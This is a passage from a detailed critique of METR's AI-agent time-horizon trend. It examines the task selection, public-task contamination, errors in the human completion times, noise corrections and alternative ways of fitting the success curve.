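The revision was a smaller change than that, because METR kept many of the tasks. If METR had drawn the two suites independently, the gap between 165 and 131 days would be about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Since the suites share tasks, chance should produce smaller gaps, which makes the observed one harder to attribute to chance, as METR also points out. The evidence suggests a real difference between the two sets of tasks but is not conclusive.

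The bootstrap also can't sample task families that METR never wrote. If the suite has no accounting tasks, neither does any resampled suite, so the interval would be just as narrow if agents were improving half as fast at accounting as at programming. Adding more tasks of the same kind narrows the interval further but provides no information about other kinds of work.

In its March 2026 note, METR says that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty in its results and that the intervals already account for it. The intervals account for chance in which tasks METR got, but not for a change in the kind of task. TH1.1 may have changed the kind of task slightly, even though every new task came from the same collection as most of the old ones.

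### Leaving tasks out

Removing tasks is an easier test than adding them, and public tasks are the obvious ones to remove. If a task and its solution are online, a model may have seen them in training. Newer models have had more chances to see them than older ones, which would make the measured doubling time too short.

METR counts 34 of the 228 tasks as public: one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. When it left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The horizon rose by 6.5 doublings between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a 10% error (0.14 of a doubling) at one end would change the doubling time by about 2%. The 80% horizons changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse on the private tasks.

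The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time. Its 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR compared it with Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that the older model did not always pass, and five of these account for the difference:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
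| RE-Bench: get a language model to solve programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: work out a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repair scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: find the formula behind a set of data | 0% | 83% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. All the RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and Claude Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the scores are genuine and that the fall only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. That is plausible, but the doubling time still depends on whether the public tasks are included. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a one-hour horizon either way, the doubling time from it to Claude Opus 4.6, about 11 months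 later, is 97 days with the public tasks and 122 days without them.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports similar tests on the original suite. The contributor first dropped the tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured from baseliners. The contributor distrusted the estimates and expected this to matter, but it made almost no difference. With or without those tasks, the trend reached month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 for models since GPT-4o. One possible reason is that the estimated tasks were mostly very hard and agents failed nearly all of them, so errors in their lengths had little effect on the curves. That would no longer hold for agents that pass them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later found that treating the human times as uncertain changed doubling times by less than 10%.

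The contributor's second test kept only HCAST tasks that nobody outside METR was known to have seen. This at first moved the projected date for month-long tasks to mid-2039. Researchers from METR replied in the comments that the filter had also removed SWAA, which METR had written itself and never published. Without SWAA, the models from before 2023 fail every remaining task and so have no horizon, and the trend covers two years instead of six.

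One of the researchers calculated that this makes the error bars on the slope 6.9 times as wide. Keeping only 32 of the 170 tasks widens them by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3, and cutting the period to a third widens them by another factor of three. Using the 2024–2025 trend on these tasks alone, the researcher got an 80% interval of early 2026 to mid-2047 for when agents would reach month-long tasks. With so few tasks, it was even hard to tell whether longer tasks were harder for agents among those that take up to an hour.

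Once the contributor put SWAA back, the date was mid-2030 for all models and mid-2029 for models since GPT-4o. These dates are about half a year and two years later, respectively, than with the full suite. On a similar selection of tasks, METR's researcher got a doubling time of roughly eight months, with large error bars, compared with seven in the paper.

In March 2026, METR found that dropping SWAA changed the horizons of recent models by less than 10%. SWAA is valuable because it constrains the early end of the trend. METR had earlier fitted a trend to HCAST results alone, using models released within six months of each other. Extrapolating that trend by one year gave horizons anywhere between 30 minutes and two years. METR could have avoided this uncertainty only by making far more tasks, and it had already spent over $150,000 on baselining.

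### Fourteen tasks and their topics

In 2025, the longest measured horizon rose from about one hour to nearly five. TH1.0 had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, so much of the year's reported progress depended on how agents performed on those tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon came out at 59 minutes, although it succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a longer horizon. The estimate was low because the model failed every attempt at tasks of two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve. Most of the six tasks in that range were capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. If the model was simply weak at cybersecurity, its short horizon had little to do with task length.

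Passing one more task could raise an agent's measured horizon by roughly 10%. Fourteen tasks covered two doublings of length, or seven per doubling, so an agent that passes every task up to its horizon and fails every longer one would gain a seventh of a doubling from one more pass. At seven months per doubling, that is a month of progress. Real agents fail some shorter tasks and pass some longer ones, and the family weights change the numbers, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

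The revision partly tested this worry, and the measured pace of 2025 barely changed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 115 days on TH1.0 and every 113 days on TH1.1. But the estimated horizon of GPT-5, which came out between them, rose by 55%. If the series had ended at GPT-5, the revision would have shortened the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 126 to 89 days.

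A more radical objection is that fitting a logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. Assuming the same slope for every model, one can get much the same trend from only the task lengths and each model's overall success rate, without knowing which tasks each model passed.

This shows that a horizon contains little more information than an overall score, but not that the growth is an artefact, because the horizon grows exponentially only if the score rises at a steady rate. People who replace the logistic curve with a straight line, or with a local average that uses only tasks of about the same length, also find exponential growth. The error bars are wider because a local fit can't use tasks far from the horizon.

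The topics of the tasks are a more serious problem. METR's published task descriptions show that most HCAST tasks of about 1.5 to 3.5 hours involve either capture-the-flag exercises or training machine-learning models. A developer who wanted a longer horizon could buy or generate training data on these topics without seeing the tasks. Even developers without that aim want their models to be good at programming, machine learning and security, and train them accordingly. The horizon may therefore grow faster on METR's suite than on work that gets less attention in training.

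None of the tests above can rule this out. The 73 new tasks all come from HCAST, and a model that has practised on cybersecurity exercises will also do well on similar private tasks. A low score without the public tasks could show that a model had memorised solutions, but targeted training would raise scores on public and private tasks alike, because the agents would actually be better at them. The doubling time would then be accurate for the kinds of work in the suite and too short for other kinds.

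## How human completion times are assigned, and what their errors do

When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it assigned new human completion times to 26 of the tasks it kept. Such corrections change the agents' horizons even if every agent passes and fails the same tasks as before. They change the doubling time only if they are proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones, or the reverse. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number too, which leaves the doubling time unchanged.

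### Who does the timing

METR wants task lengths to reflect how long the work takes people who would normally do it. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk, that timing random people would not be very informative. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that timing only people who can do a task compresses the scale. For example, multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving an easy differential equation for someone who has learned how, though far fewer people have. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Models already answer questions that few people can, yet fail at simple errands, and he hopes that human time more closely reflects the number of actions a task requires.

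METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional networks, to time the HCAST tasks, and they made 563 attempts. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes these details and the pay terms from METR's paper on HCAST. Participants earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth another $25 to $150 an hour. The bonus for completing a task was half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. The fastest person got a further bonus of the full hourly rate times that average. METR recorded participants' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

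In RE-Bench, people instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and they could use AI tools. Kwa and colleagues note that the tools may have raised the human scores, which serve as the passing threshold for agents. A threshold that is too high on eight-hour tasks lowers the measured time horizons only of agents good enough to come near it, so it would make the measured doubling time slightly too long.

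Recorded completion times also include time spent reading the instructions. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the recorded times of short tasks proportionally more than those of long ones. If it added four minutes to every task, four minutes of real work would be recorded as eight, and an hour's work as 64 minutes. The two tasks would then be 3.0 doublings apart instead of 3.9, and the measured doubling time over that range would be 30% too long.

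### Why only successes count

Of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench in the original study, only 286 succeeded. METR ignores the rest when it sets a task's length. Kwa and colleagues say this is because using the failures properly would take many more attempts per task, and because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise, and others got bored or were interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up, because they could expect to earn more on another task.

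Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one person completes a task in two hours and two others give up after four. METR records two hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, would treat each failure as a completion time of more than four hours. The simplest version assumes the same chance of finishing in every hour. Its estimate is the total time worked divided by the number of successes, which is ten hours in this example.

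This error changes the slope of the trend, because fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded on many of the longer tasks, and the recorded times there are probably the most understated. Kwa and colleagues conclude that they may be underestimating the pace of improvement. In its July 2025 study of other domains, METR did adjust for human success rates where it had them, treating a task as longer if fewer people could do it.

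The size of the bias is hard to know, because nobody has separated the baseliners' failures caused by task difficulty from those caused by boredom. Although METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours when they fitted METR's success curve to the baseliners' own results. They consider that figure artificially low.

METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Completion times are roughly log-normal, so a person is about as likely to take three times the usual time as a third of it, and the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. It also predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average does. Switching to the ordinary average would raise the averages by about 25%, according to METR's January 2026 note on limitations. That would mostly shift the horizons together, but it would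 also change the trend's slope slightly, because tasks with only one time, or only an estimate, would keep their current values.

### When an estimate stands in

If nobody attempted a task under timed conditions, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. The evidence for an estimate includes times from similar tasks and from quality-control runs that didn't follow the strict timing rules. In the original suite, 21 tasks had estimated lengths.

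Estimated completion times are most common among long tasks, where the newest agents' horizons now lie. In TH1.0, six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had human baselines. In TH1.1, according to METR, five of the 31 do, and the other 26 have estimates. The five may well be the five RE-Bench tasks, whose length METR fixed at eight hours in advance, because few people would finish a longer HCAST task when METR paid for only eight hours.

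*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that no baseliner ever completed the contributor's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited. Both were paid more if the number of hours was higher. The contributor trusts the playtester's honesty but is uneasy about the incentive. If other contributors had the same arrangement and some of them rounded up, the times for long tasks would be overestimated and the measured doubling time would be too short. Ignoring failed attempts causes the opposite error, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

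### How noisy the lengths are

Even without systematic bias, the recorded lengths are noisy. For METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry assumed that each successful time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated the spread of that factor from tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of single successful times fall within a factor of three of the true length. For a task that really takes two hours, roughly one timed success in ten would come out below 40 minutes and one in ten above six hours. Averaging three successes would put 80% of the resulting lengths within a factor of about 1.8.

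Barry compared the researchers' estimates with successful baselines recorded later for the same tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the baseline times. This is only modestly worse than a single timed attempt, but averaging can't reduce the error when a task has just one estimate. The comparison also covers only tasks that somebody completed, and estimates may be worse for tasks that nobody did.

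According to Korenblit, a data-science student who independently re-analyzed METR's published data, Barry also said that about 60% of estimates fall within a factor of three of the real baseline. That figure implies more noise than Korenblit had first assumed, but refitting with it changed the results little. Korenblit also found that the errors in human times have heavier tails than a log-normal distribution allows, and that the extreme errors come mostly from people who took far too long.

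Random errors of this kind tend to make the longest recorded times in the suite too long. Few tasks take 16 hours, and many take between two and eight, so a task recorded at 16 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that was overestimated than a longer one that was underestimated. Suppose the true lengths centre on one hour, two-thirds of them lie between 13 minutes and 4.5 hours, and estimates are as noisy as Barry found. The best guess for the true length of a task recorded at 16 hours is then about 6.4 hours.

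This hardly affects a weak model, because it fails the longest tasks whether they take 6 hours or 16, and its horizon depends on tasks of a few minutes. A strong model passes some of the longest tasks and is credited with their recorded lengths, so its 50% horizon comes out too long. Noise that is equally large at every length can therefore still steepen the trend once models' horizons approach the length of the suite's longest tasks, making the measured doubling time too short.

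The noise affects 80% horizons differently, lowering them for strong and weak models alike. If a task recorded at ten minutes really takes an hour, agents that fail it appear to have failed an easy task, and the fitted curve flattens to fit these failures.

### Two ways of correcting for the noise

The task lengths can't be corrected afterwards, so Barry tried two indirect checks. The first was to cap every task at eight hours, because several tasks probably do take at least that long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and affected older models and 80% horizons less. Some of that drop occurs simply because shortening tasks always shortens horizons. Some models still had 50% horizons above eight hours, which Barry takes as a sign that the long horizons don't come from gross overestimates of the longest tasks. But the cap doesn't correct smaller errors, such as a task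 recorded at six hours that really takes two.

The second check, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), starts from the observation that although noise can't be removed from the data, more can be added. Barry's version works as follows:

1. Set the amount of noise already in each task length. Estimates have the most, tasks with several baselines have less, and SWAA tasks have none.
2. Add extra noise equal to some multiple λ of the existing variance, and refit the success curve. Repeat this 200 times for each value of λ.
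3. Fit a curve to the results, on the assumption that the horizon grows in proportion to e^(βλ).
4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where the added noise would exactly cancel the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by e^(−β).

The correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. On private tasks alone, the horizon falls by 26%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Barry summarizes the reduction as 25 to 40%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon.

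These numbers are very uncertain. A 36% correction implies that doubling the noise raises the horizon by about 57% on average, but in Barry's simulations the increase ranged from zero to 150%. The method also extrapolates to data cleaner than any observed, where the curve can't be checked, and it assumes log-normal errors without the heavy tails that Korenblit found. Overall, Barry thinks noise may inflate the 50% horizons of frontier models enough to warrant a cut of about 30%, but he can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

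The corrected figure depends less on the choice of curve than the uncorrected one. If all models share one slope, Claude Opus 4.6's uncorrected horizon is shorter, and SIMEX lowers it by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Much of the error from noise probably comes from flattening the strongest model's curve, which a shared slope largely prevents.

The effect on the doubling time depends on the period. The table shows the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 if only the newer model's horizon changes:

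| Change to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 97 days |
| −15% (cap at eight hours) | 103 days |
| −36% (SIMEX) | 118 days |
| −60% (Barry's outer limit) | 153 days |

The SIMEX correction matters less over a longer period. From the first GPT-4, in March 2023, to Claude Opus 4.6, it lengthens the doubling time only from about 4.6 months to 5.0.

Kwa and colleagues had earlier tested the effect of random noise in task lengths by multiplying every length by a factor drawn from the spread of real baseline times, and found minimal impact on their results. Their strongest model, o3, had a horizon of under two hours, well within the suite's range of task lengths. The same test would be less reassuring for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

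### Maintainers and contractors

Another kind of error comes from the choice of people rather than from chance. An example is the comparison by Kwa and colleagues of repository maintainers with outside contractors. Maintainers graded the fixes as they would review a colleague's work, with 1 for a fix they could accept as it stood and 0.25 for one that needed changes first. Four issues have times for both groups:

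| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Grade of contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |
| 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 0.25 |

The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. One issue, which required simple comments across ten Python files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed all of their roughly 30 combined attempts, as one might expect from the contractor's time. The match is partly a coincidence, because the contractors struggled with unfamiliar tools, while the models knew the tools but got lost in the larger codebase.

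If the ratio of contractors' to maintainers' times were the same for every task, the choice between them would shift the horizons without changing their doubling time. Here the ratio is smaller for the longer issue. Taken at face value, this means that horizons would double faster in maintainers' time than in contractors' time, because an increase from 5 to 20 minutes for maintainers is an increase of only about 40% for contractors. But there is only one longer issue, and the contractor didn't finish fixing it, so the true ratio is probably higher than six. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the choice shifts horizons a lot, but very weak evidence that it changes their doubling time.

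### Changed labels on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a clearer case of time labels changing a trend. Its annotators sorted the software fixes into four bands by how long they would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues gave each task the geometric mean of its band's limits, which made the four lengths 3.9 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours. They then computed horizons for six models from published results:

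| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 17 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

The doubling time is 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's tasks, and the weakest models account for most of the gap. Claude 3 Opus's horizon is nearly eight times as long on METR's tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's is slightly shorter on METR's tasks.

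To check the labels, METR had its own baseliners do six of the tasks. Four were labeled as taking less than 15 minutes, but the baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes. The other two were labeled as taking one to four hours, and both took between two and three hours. The annotators' estimates were about right for the longer tasks but too low by a factor of eight for the shortest ones.

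An error like this is enough to explain the whole gap. The annotators' times rise from 3.9 to 120 minutes, or 4.9 doublings, while the baseliners' rise from 33 to 132 minutes, or 2.0 doublings. Each doubling in the annotators' times therefore corresponds to about 0.4 of a doubling in the baseliners'. Dividing the 70 days by this ratio, with every agent's score unchanged, gives a doubling time of about 173 days, a little longer than the 143 days on METR's own tasks.

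The 173-day figure is only rough because it rests on six timed tasks. The two benchmarks also contain different work, which could change the doubling time even if the time annotations were perfect. Kwa and colleagues say only that the annotations may explain the faster trend. Still, horizons that depend on guessed times deserve suspicion if nobody has checked the guesses for both the shortest and longest tasks.

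### Witkin's criticism and METR's answers

Witkin argues that METR's human times are too poor to support any conclusion. The 97 HCAST tasks have 286 successful completions, about three per task, from a small group of people within METR's professional circle, many of whom completed several tasks. METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. Witkin also cites the maintainer comparison and the time people spent reading instructions, and concludes that the recorded times are inflated, possibly by a lot.

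METR didn't comment before the piece appeared, but it concedes some of this elsewhere. On its page of current measurements, METR says the recorded times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals know much more about the context of their daily work. In its January 2026 note, it says that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners, and that different conventions could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. METR thought consistency mattered most.

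The argument that hourly pay encouraged people to stretch out tasks is weaker than it looks, because they could have earned the same rate on the next task, with a chance of another bonus for completing it. Stalling would mainly benefit someone who had no other task to move on to. Kwa and colleagues say the incentive was instead to give up early. Neither side has data on how often people stalled.

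Witkin recognizes that inflating every completion time by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged, but argues that the errors are uneven. A larger random sample would include more specialists, who might do long tasks much faster but could save little time on very short ones. Completion times would then fall more for long tasks than for short ones, and the true doubling time would be longer than METR's. This is possible, but the limited evidence mostly points the other way. Reading time inflates completion times more for short tasks than for long ones, and in the repository comparison, specialists had their largest advantage on the five-minute issues.

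Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times, as Barry also acknowledges. Using the same people repeatedly is a problem for Barry's corrections too, because the corrections treat errors on different tasks as independent. If one slow person did several of the long tasks, the errors in those times wouldn't average out.

Replying to readers of Transformer, which published the piece, Witkin went further, saying that the graph shouldn't change anyone's views unless they doubted that AI was improving at software engineering. That is too strong for the long-run trend. Between GPT-2 and o3, the measured horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, or 11.7 doublings. For the true doubling time to be twice METR's figure, half of those doublings would have to come from timing errors. If the two-second tasks are timed correctly, tasks recorded at 110 minutes must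 then actually take about two minutes. The evidence on baseliners doesn't suggest an error that large.

METR's January note makes a similar argument from the wide range of task lengths, but it also includes a caveat from Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. If the recorded lengths were correct at one hour but 1.5 times too long at around five hours, the doubling time from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 would be only about 5% longer than measured. But the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 would be 149 days instead of 113.

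## Refitting the same runs with other success curves

An agent's horizon depends on the curve that researchers fit to the task lengths and recorded passes and failures, even if all of these data are correct. For example, METR corrected a fitting error on 3 March 2026, and the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### The penalty on steep slopes

METR's program was supposed to choose, for each agent, the horizon and slope that made its passes and failures most probable. METR's March 2026 note, by Alexander Barry, explains that the program had maximised a different quantity:

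C × log-likelihood − β²

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the agent's results, and β is the slope. Statisticians often subtract a penalty like β² to keep a fitted number from becoming extreme when data are scarce. With C set to 10, the penalty made every curve slightly flatter than the results warranted. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

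Flattening the curve lengthens the horizons of strong agents and shortens those of weak ones. At any given slope, the best-fitting horizon is the one that makes the predicted number of passes across the suite equal the agent's actual number, after weighting. A flatter curve predicts more failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and more passes on longer ones. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong agent's horizon, so flattening lowers the predicted total, and the horizon has to rise until the totals match again. For a weak agent, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the predicted total goes up and the horizon has to fall.

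An invented suite of ten tasks, lasting 1, 2, 4, ..., 512 minutes, shows how this affects a doubling time. The success rates of two agents fit a slope of 1 exactly. In the last column, the slope is forced down to 0.5 while each agent's expected number of passes stays the same.

| | Slope of 1 | Slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent's horizon | 4 min | 2.8 min |
| Strong agent's horizon | 128 min | 183 min |
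| Doublings between them | 5 | 6 |

If the two agents came out 30 months apart, the horizon would double every six months with the correct slope and every five months with the flattened one. METR's penalty changed the slopes much less than this, but in the same direction. Barry found that it tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong models, with little change in between. The mistake therefore made the measured doubling time somewhat too short. It also generally lowered 80% horizons, especially those of earlier models.

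### Failures on easy tasks

A curve can also come out too flat without any penalty, because agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them. METR's logistic curve has thin tails, so its predicted chance of failure shrinks very quickly as tasks get shorter. Each attempt lowers the log-likelihood by the natural logarithm of one over the probability that the curve gave to the actual result. Failing a task with a predicted success rate of 50% lowers it by 0.7, while failing one with a predicted rate of 99.9% lowers it by 6.9. A flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks and so avoids most of this reduction.

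At the other end of the suite, the longest tasks do little to keep the curve from flattening. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, so a strong agent's curve can predict too many passes on 60-hour tasks, and there are no results to correct the fit.

Barry tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest 50% horizon at the time. He changed all its results on tasks below 15 minutes to passes and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Without the short-task failures, the slope of the fitted curve rose from about 0.4 per doubling of task length to between 0.6 and 0.7, judging by the ratio of the two horizons.

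This is an awkward property for a measure of ability, because a developer who removed a model's careless errors on five-minute tasks, and changed nothing else, would see the model's headline horizon fall by a quarter. But only Claude Opus 4.6 showed a substantial reduction in this test. Barry thinks this is because its horizon was closest to the longest tasks in the suite, where the fewest results constrain the fit. Later models with longer horizons would presumably be at least as sensitive.

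### Eleven other ways to fit the curve

Barry then refitted the same runs in eleven other ways. Some kept the logistic curve and changed one assumption:

- A shared slope. All models have the same slope, and only the horizon differs between them.
- A reliability ceiling. The curve's predictions are multiplied by 0.995, so that every model has at least a one-in-200 chance of failing even the easiest task. Barry took the rate loosely from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts.
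- A ceiling with correlated attempts. Repeated attempts at one task share a success rate, which can differ somewhat from the rate the curve predicts.
- Least squares. The fit minimises the squared gap between predicted and observed success rates, so a surprising failure costs at most 1 instead of 6.9 or more.

Other methods changed the shape of the curve. A Cauchy curve looks like the logistic in the middle but has extremely thick tails, and Barry fitted it both by likelihood and by least squares. A Weibull curve comes from survival analysis. The last four methods assume almost no particular shape. They are a local regression that uses the half of the tasks nearest to each length, two kinds of curve that can bend but never rise, and a plain average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

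For Claude Opus 4.6, the longest 50% horizon from a reasonable method was about 1.5 times the shortest, and 80% horizons differed by up to a factor of two. The alternative methods mostly lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. For recent models, the reductions reached 35% and the increases reached 100%. The results generally stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which is not hard because the intervals are so wide.

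Barry also corrected several of these fits for noise in the task lengths and published the percentage changes. Undoing the corrections gives the approximate horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 from the same tasks and the same runs:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's) | 12.0 hours | 70 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 min |
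| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 min |

The reliability ceiling makes surprisingly little difference, given that perfect results on short tasks would shorten the horizon by three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 may fail short tasks more than once in 200 attempts, in which case a ceiling of 99.5% is too high to account for all the failures.

To judge which curve to trust most, Barry compared how well each predicts held-out results. For every model and task family, he fitted each curve without that model's results on that family, then used it to predict them. He left out whole families because the model's results on similar tasks would have made the prediction too easy. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best, on both squared error and likelihood. The local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits, including METR's old fit with the mistake in it, were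 about equally good.

A mistake that lengthened some horizons by up to a quarter barely affected the predictions in cross-validation, because horizons near the edge of the suite depend on the part of the curve with the fewest tasks to predict. A curve can therefore predict well on average over the 228 tasks and still give an inaccurate 50% horizon for the strongest model.

The shared slope is still the best-supported choice. Barry arrived at it by pulling each model's slope toward the average with increasing strength, and predictions kept improving until all the slopes were identical. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with a larger set of scores, and the shared slope beat METR's usual fit on 11 of 12. The exception was one of the scores that measure only how well a fit locates the 50% horizon.

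A shared slope can predict better even if the models' true slopes differ somewhat, because with so few tasks each model's own fitted slope is noisy. Among the strongest models, the separately fitted slopes fall from older to newer. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a re-analysis of METR's runs by Zhao (2026), the fits correspond to slopes per doubling of about 0.63 for o3, 0.56 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.46 for GPT-5.2 and 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer models may be more uneven, passing some very long tasks and failing some short ones. Or the slopes may fall because horizons are approaching the lengths of the suite's longest tasks, where noisy task lengths and a few failures on short tasks can flatten a curve. If the unevenness is real, the shared slope understates the newest models' 50% horizons.

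### A curve with bends in it

All the logistic fits assume that tasks get harder for agents by the same amount each time their length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026, in their re-analysis of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Their first model keeps the shared slope but replaces the logarithm of task length with a conversion curve f:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

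Here α is the agent's ability, t is the task length and β is the same for all agents. If f is a straight line, this is the logistic curve with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian instead make f a monotone spline, a smooth curve built from several polynomial pieces that can bend but never fall. Barry had also tried splines, but they did no better than the shared-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because he fitted a separate spline to each model. When all 26 models share one spline, the results of every model help determine each bend.

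Nguyen and Fithian's second model is a full item-response model, in which every task has its own difficulty. This difficulty is f(log₂ t), the typical value for tasks of length t, plus one random amount shared by the task family and another for the task itself. Both random amounts can vary more at some task lengths than at others. To get an agent's success curve, they average its chance of success over the difficulties that a new task of each length might have.

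The second model also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. In METR's data, the attempts either all pass or all fail in 83% of agent–task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and the shared-slope curve gave the right success rates. The eighth attempt at a task therefore adds little to the first seven, so the model gives less weight to pairs with many attempts.

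Nguyen and Fithian compared both models with the shared-slope logistic on held-out results, leaving out about a fifth of the 79 task families at a time. They used 12 metrics, made up of four scores with three task weightings each. Two scores measure the accuracy of predicted success rates at all task lengths, and the other two measure only the accuracy of the 50% and 80% horizons. The score for the 50% horizon penalizes a failure on a task shorter than the horizon as much as a pass on a longer one, so a misplaced horizon leads to many penalties of one kind.

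Both new curves had better point scores than the baseline on all 12 metrics. The metrics are all computed from the same predictions on the same tasks, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. Much of the gain also comes from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, and the new curves have a clear advantage only in the pooled comparison.

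The six models benefit because their horizons lie between 2 and 30 minutes, where the conversion curve has a flat stretch that a logistic curve does not follow. Letting the curve bend changes these models' horizons substantially and moves some outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the three curves nearly coincide.

On METR's plot, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is much easier. Almost all of it lies on the flat stretch, so a small gain in ability is enough, while the second requires agents to pass considerably harder tasks. In their fit, a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success at every task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Elsewhere on the scale, the success rates of two models whose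 horizons differ by a factor of nearly four would be much further apart.

METR's straight line can't follow the bend, so this doesn't show up as a sudden jump in METR's published trend around the time of GPT-4. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores from their second model with two constants and compared them with METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. The scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did.

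They attribute the coincidence to the flat stretch being small. An agent's ability score depends on its results on every task in the suite, and the straight line is nearly right over the whole suite. METR's fit therefore estimates ability well, even where it converts ability into minutes badly. They think that if the conversion curve does bend, METR's numbers are still useful as measures of ability but should not be called time horizons.

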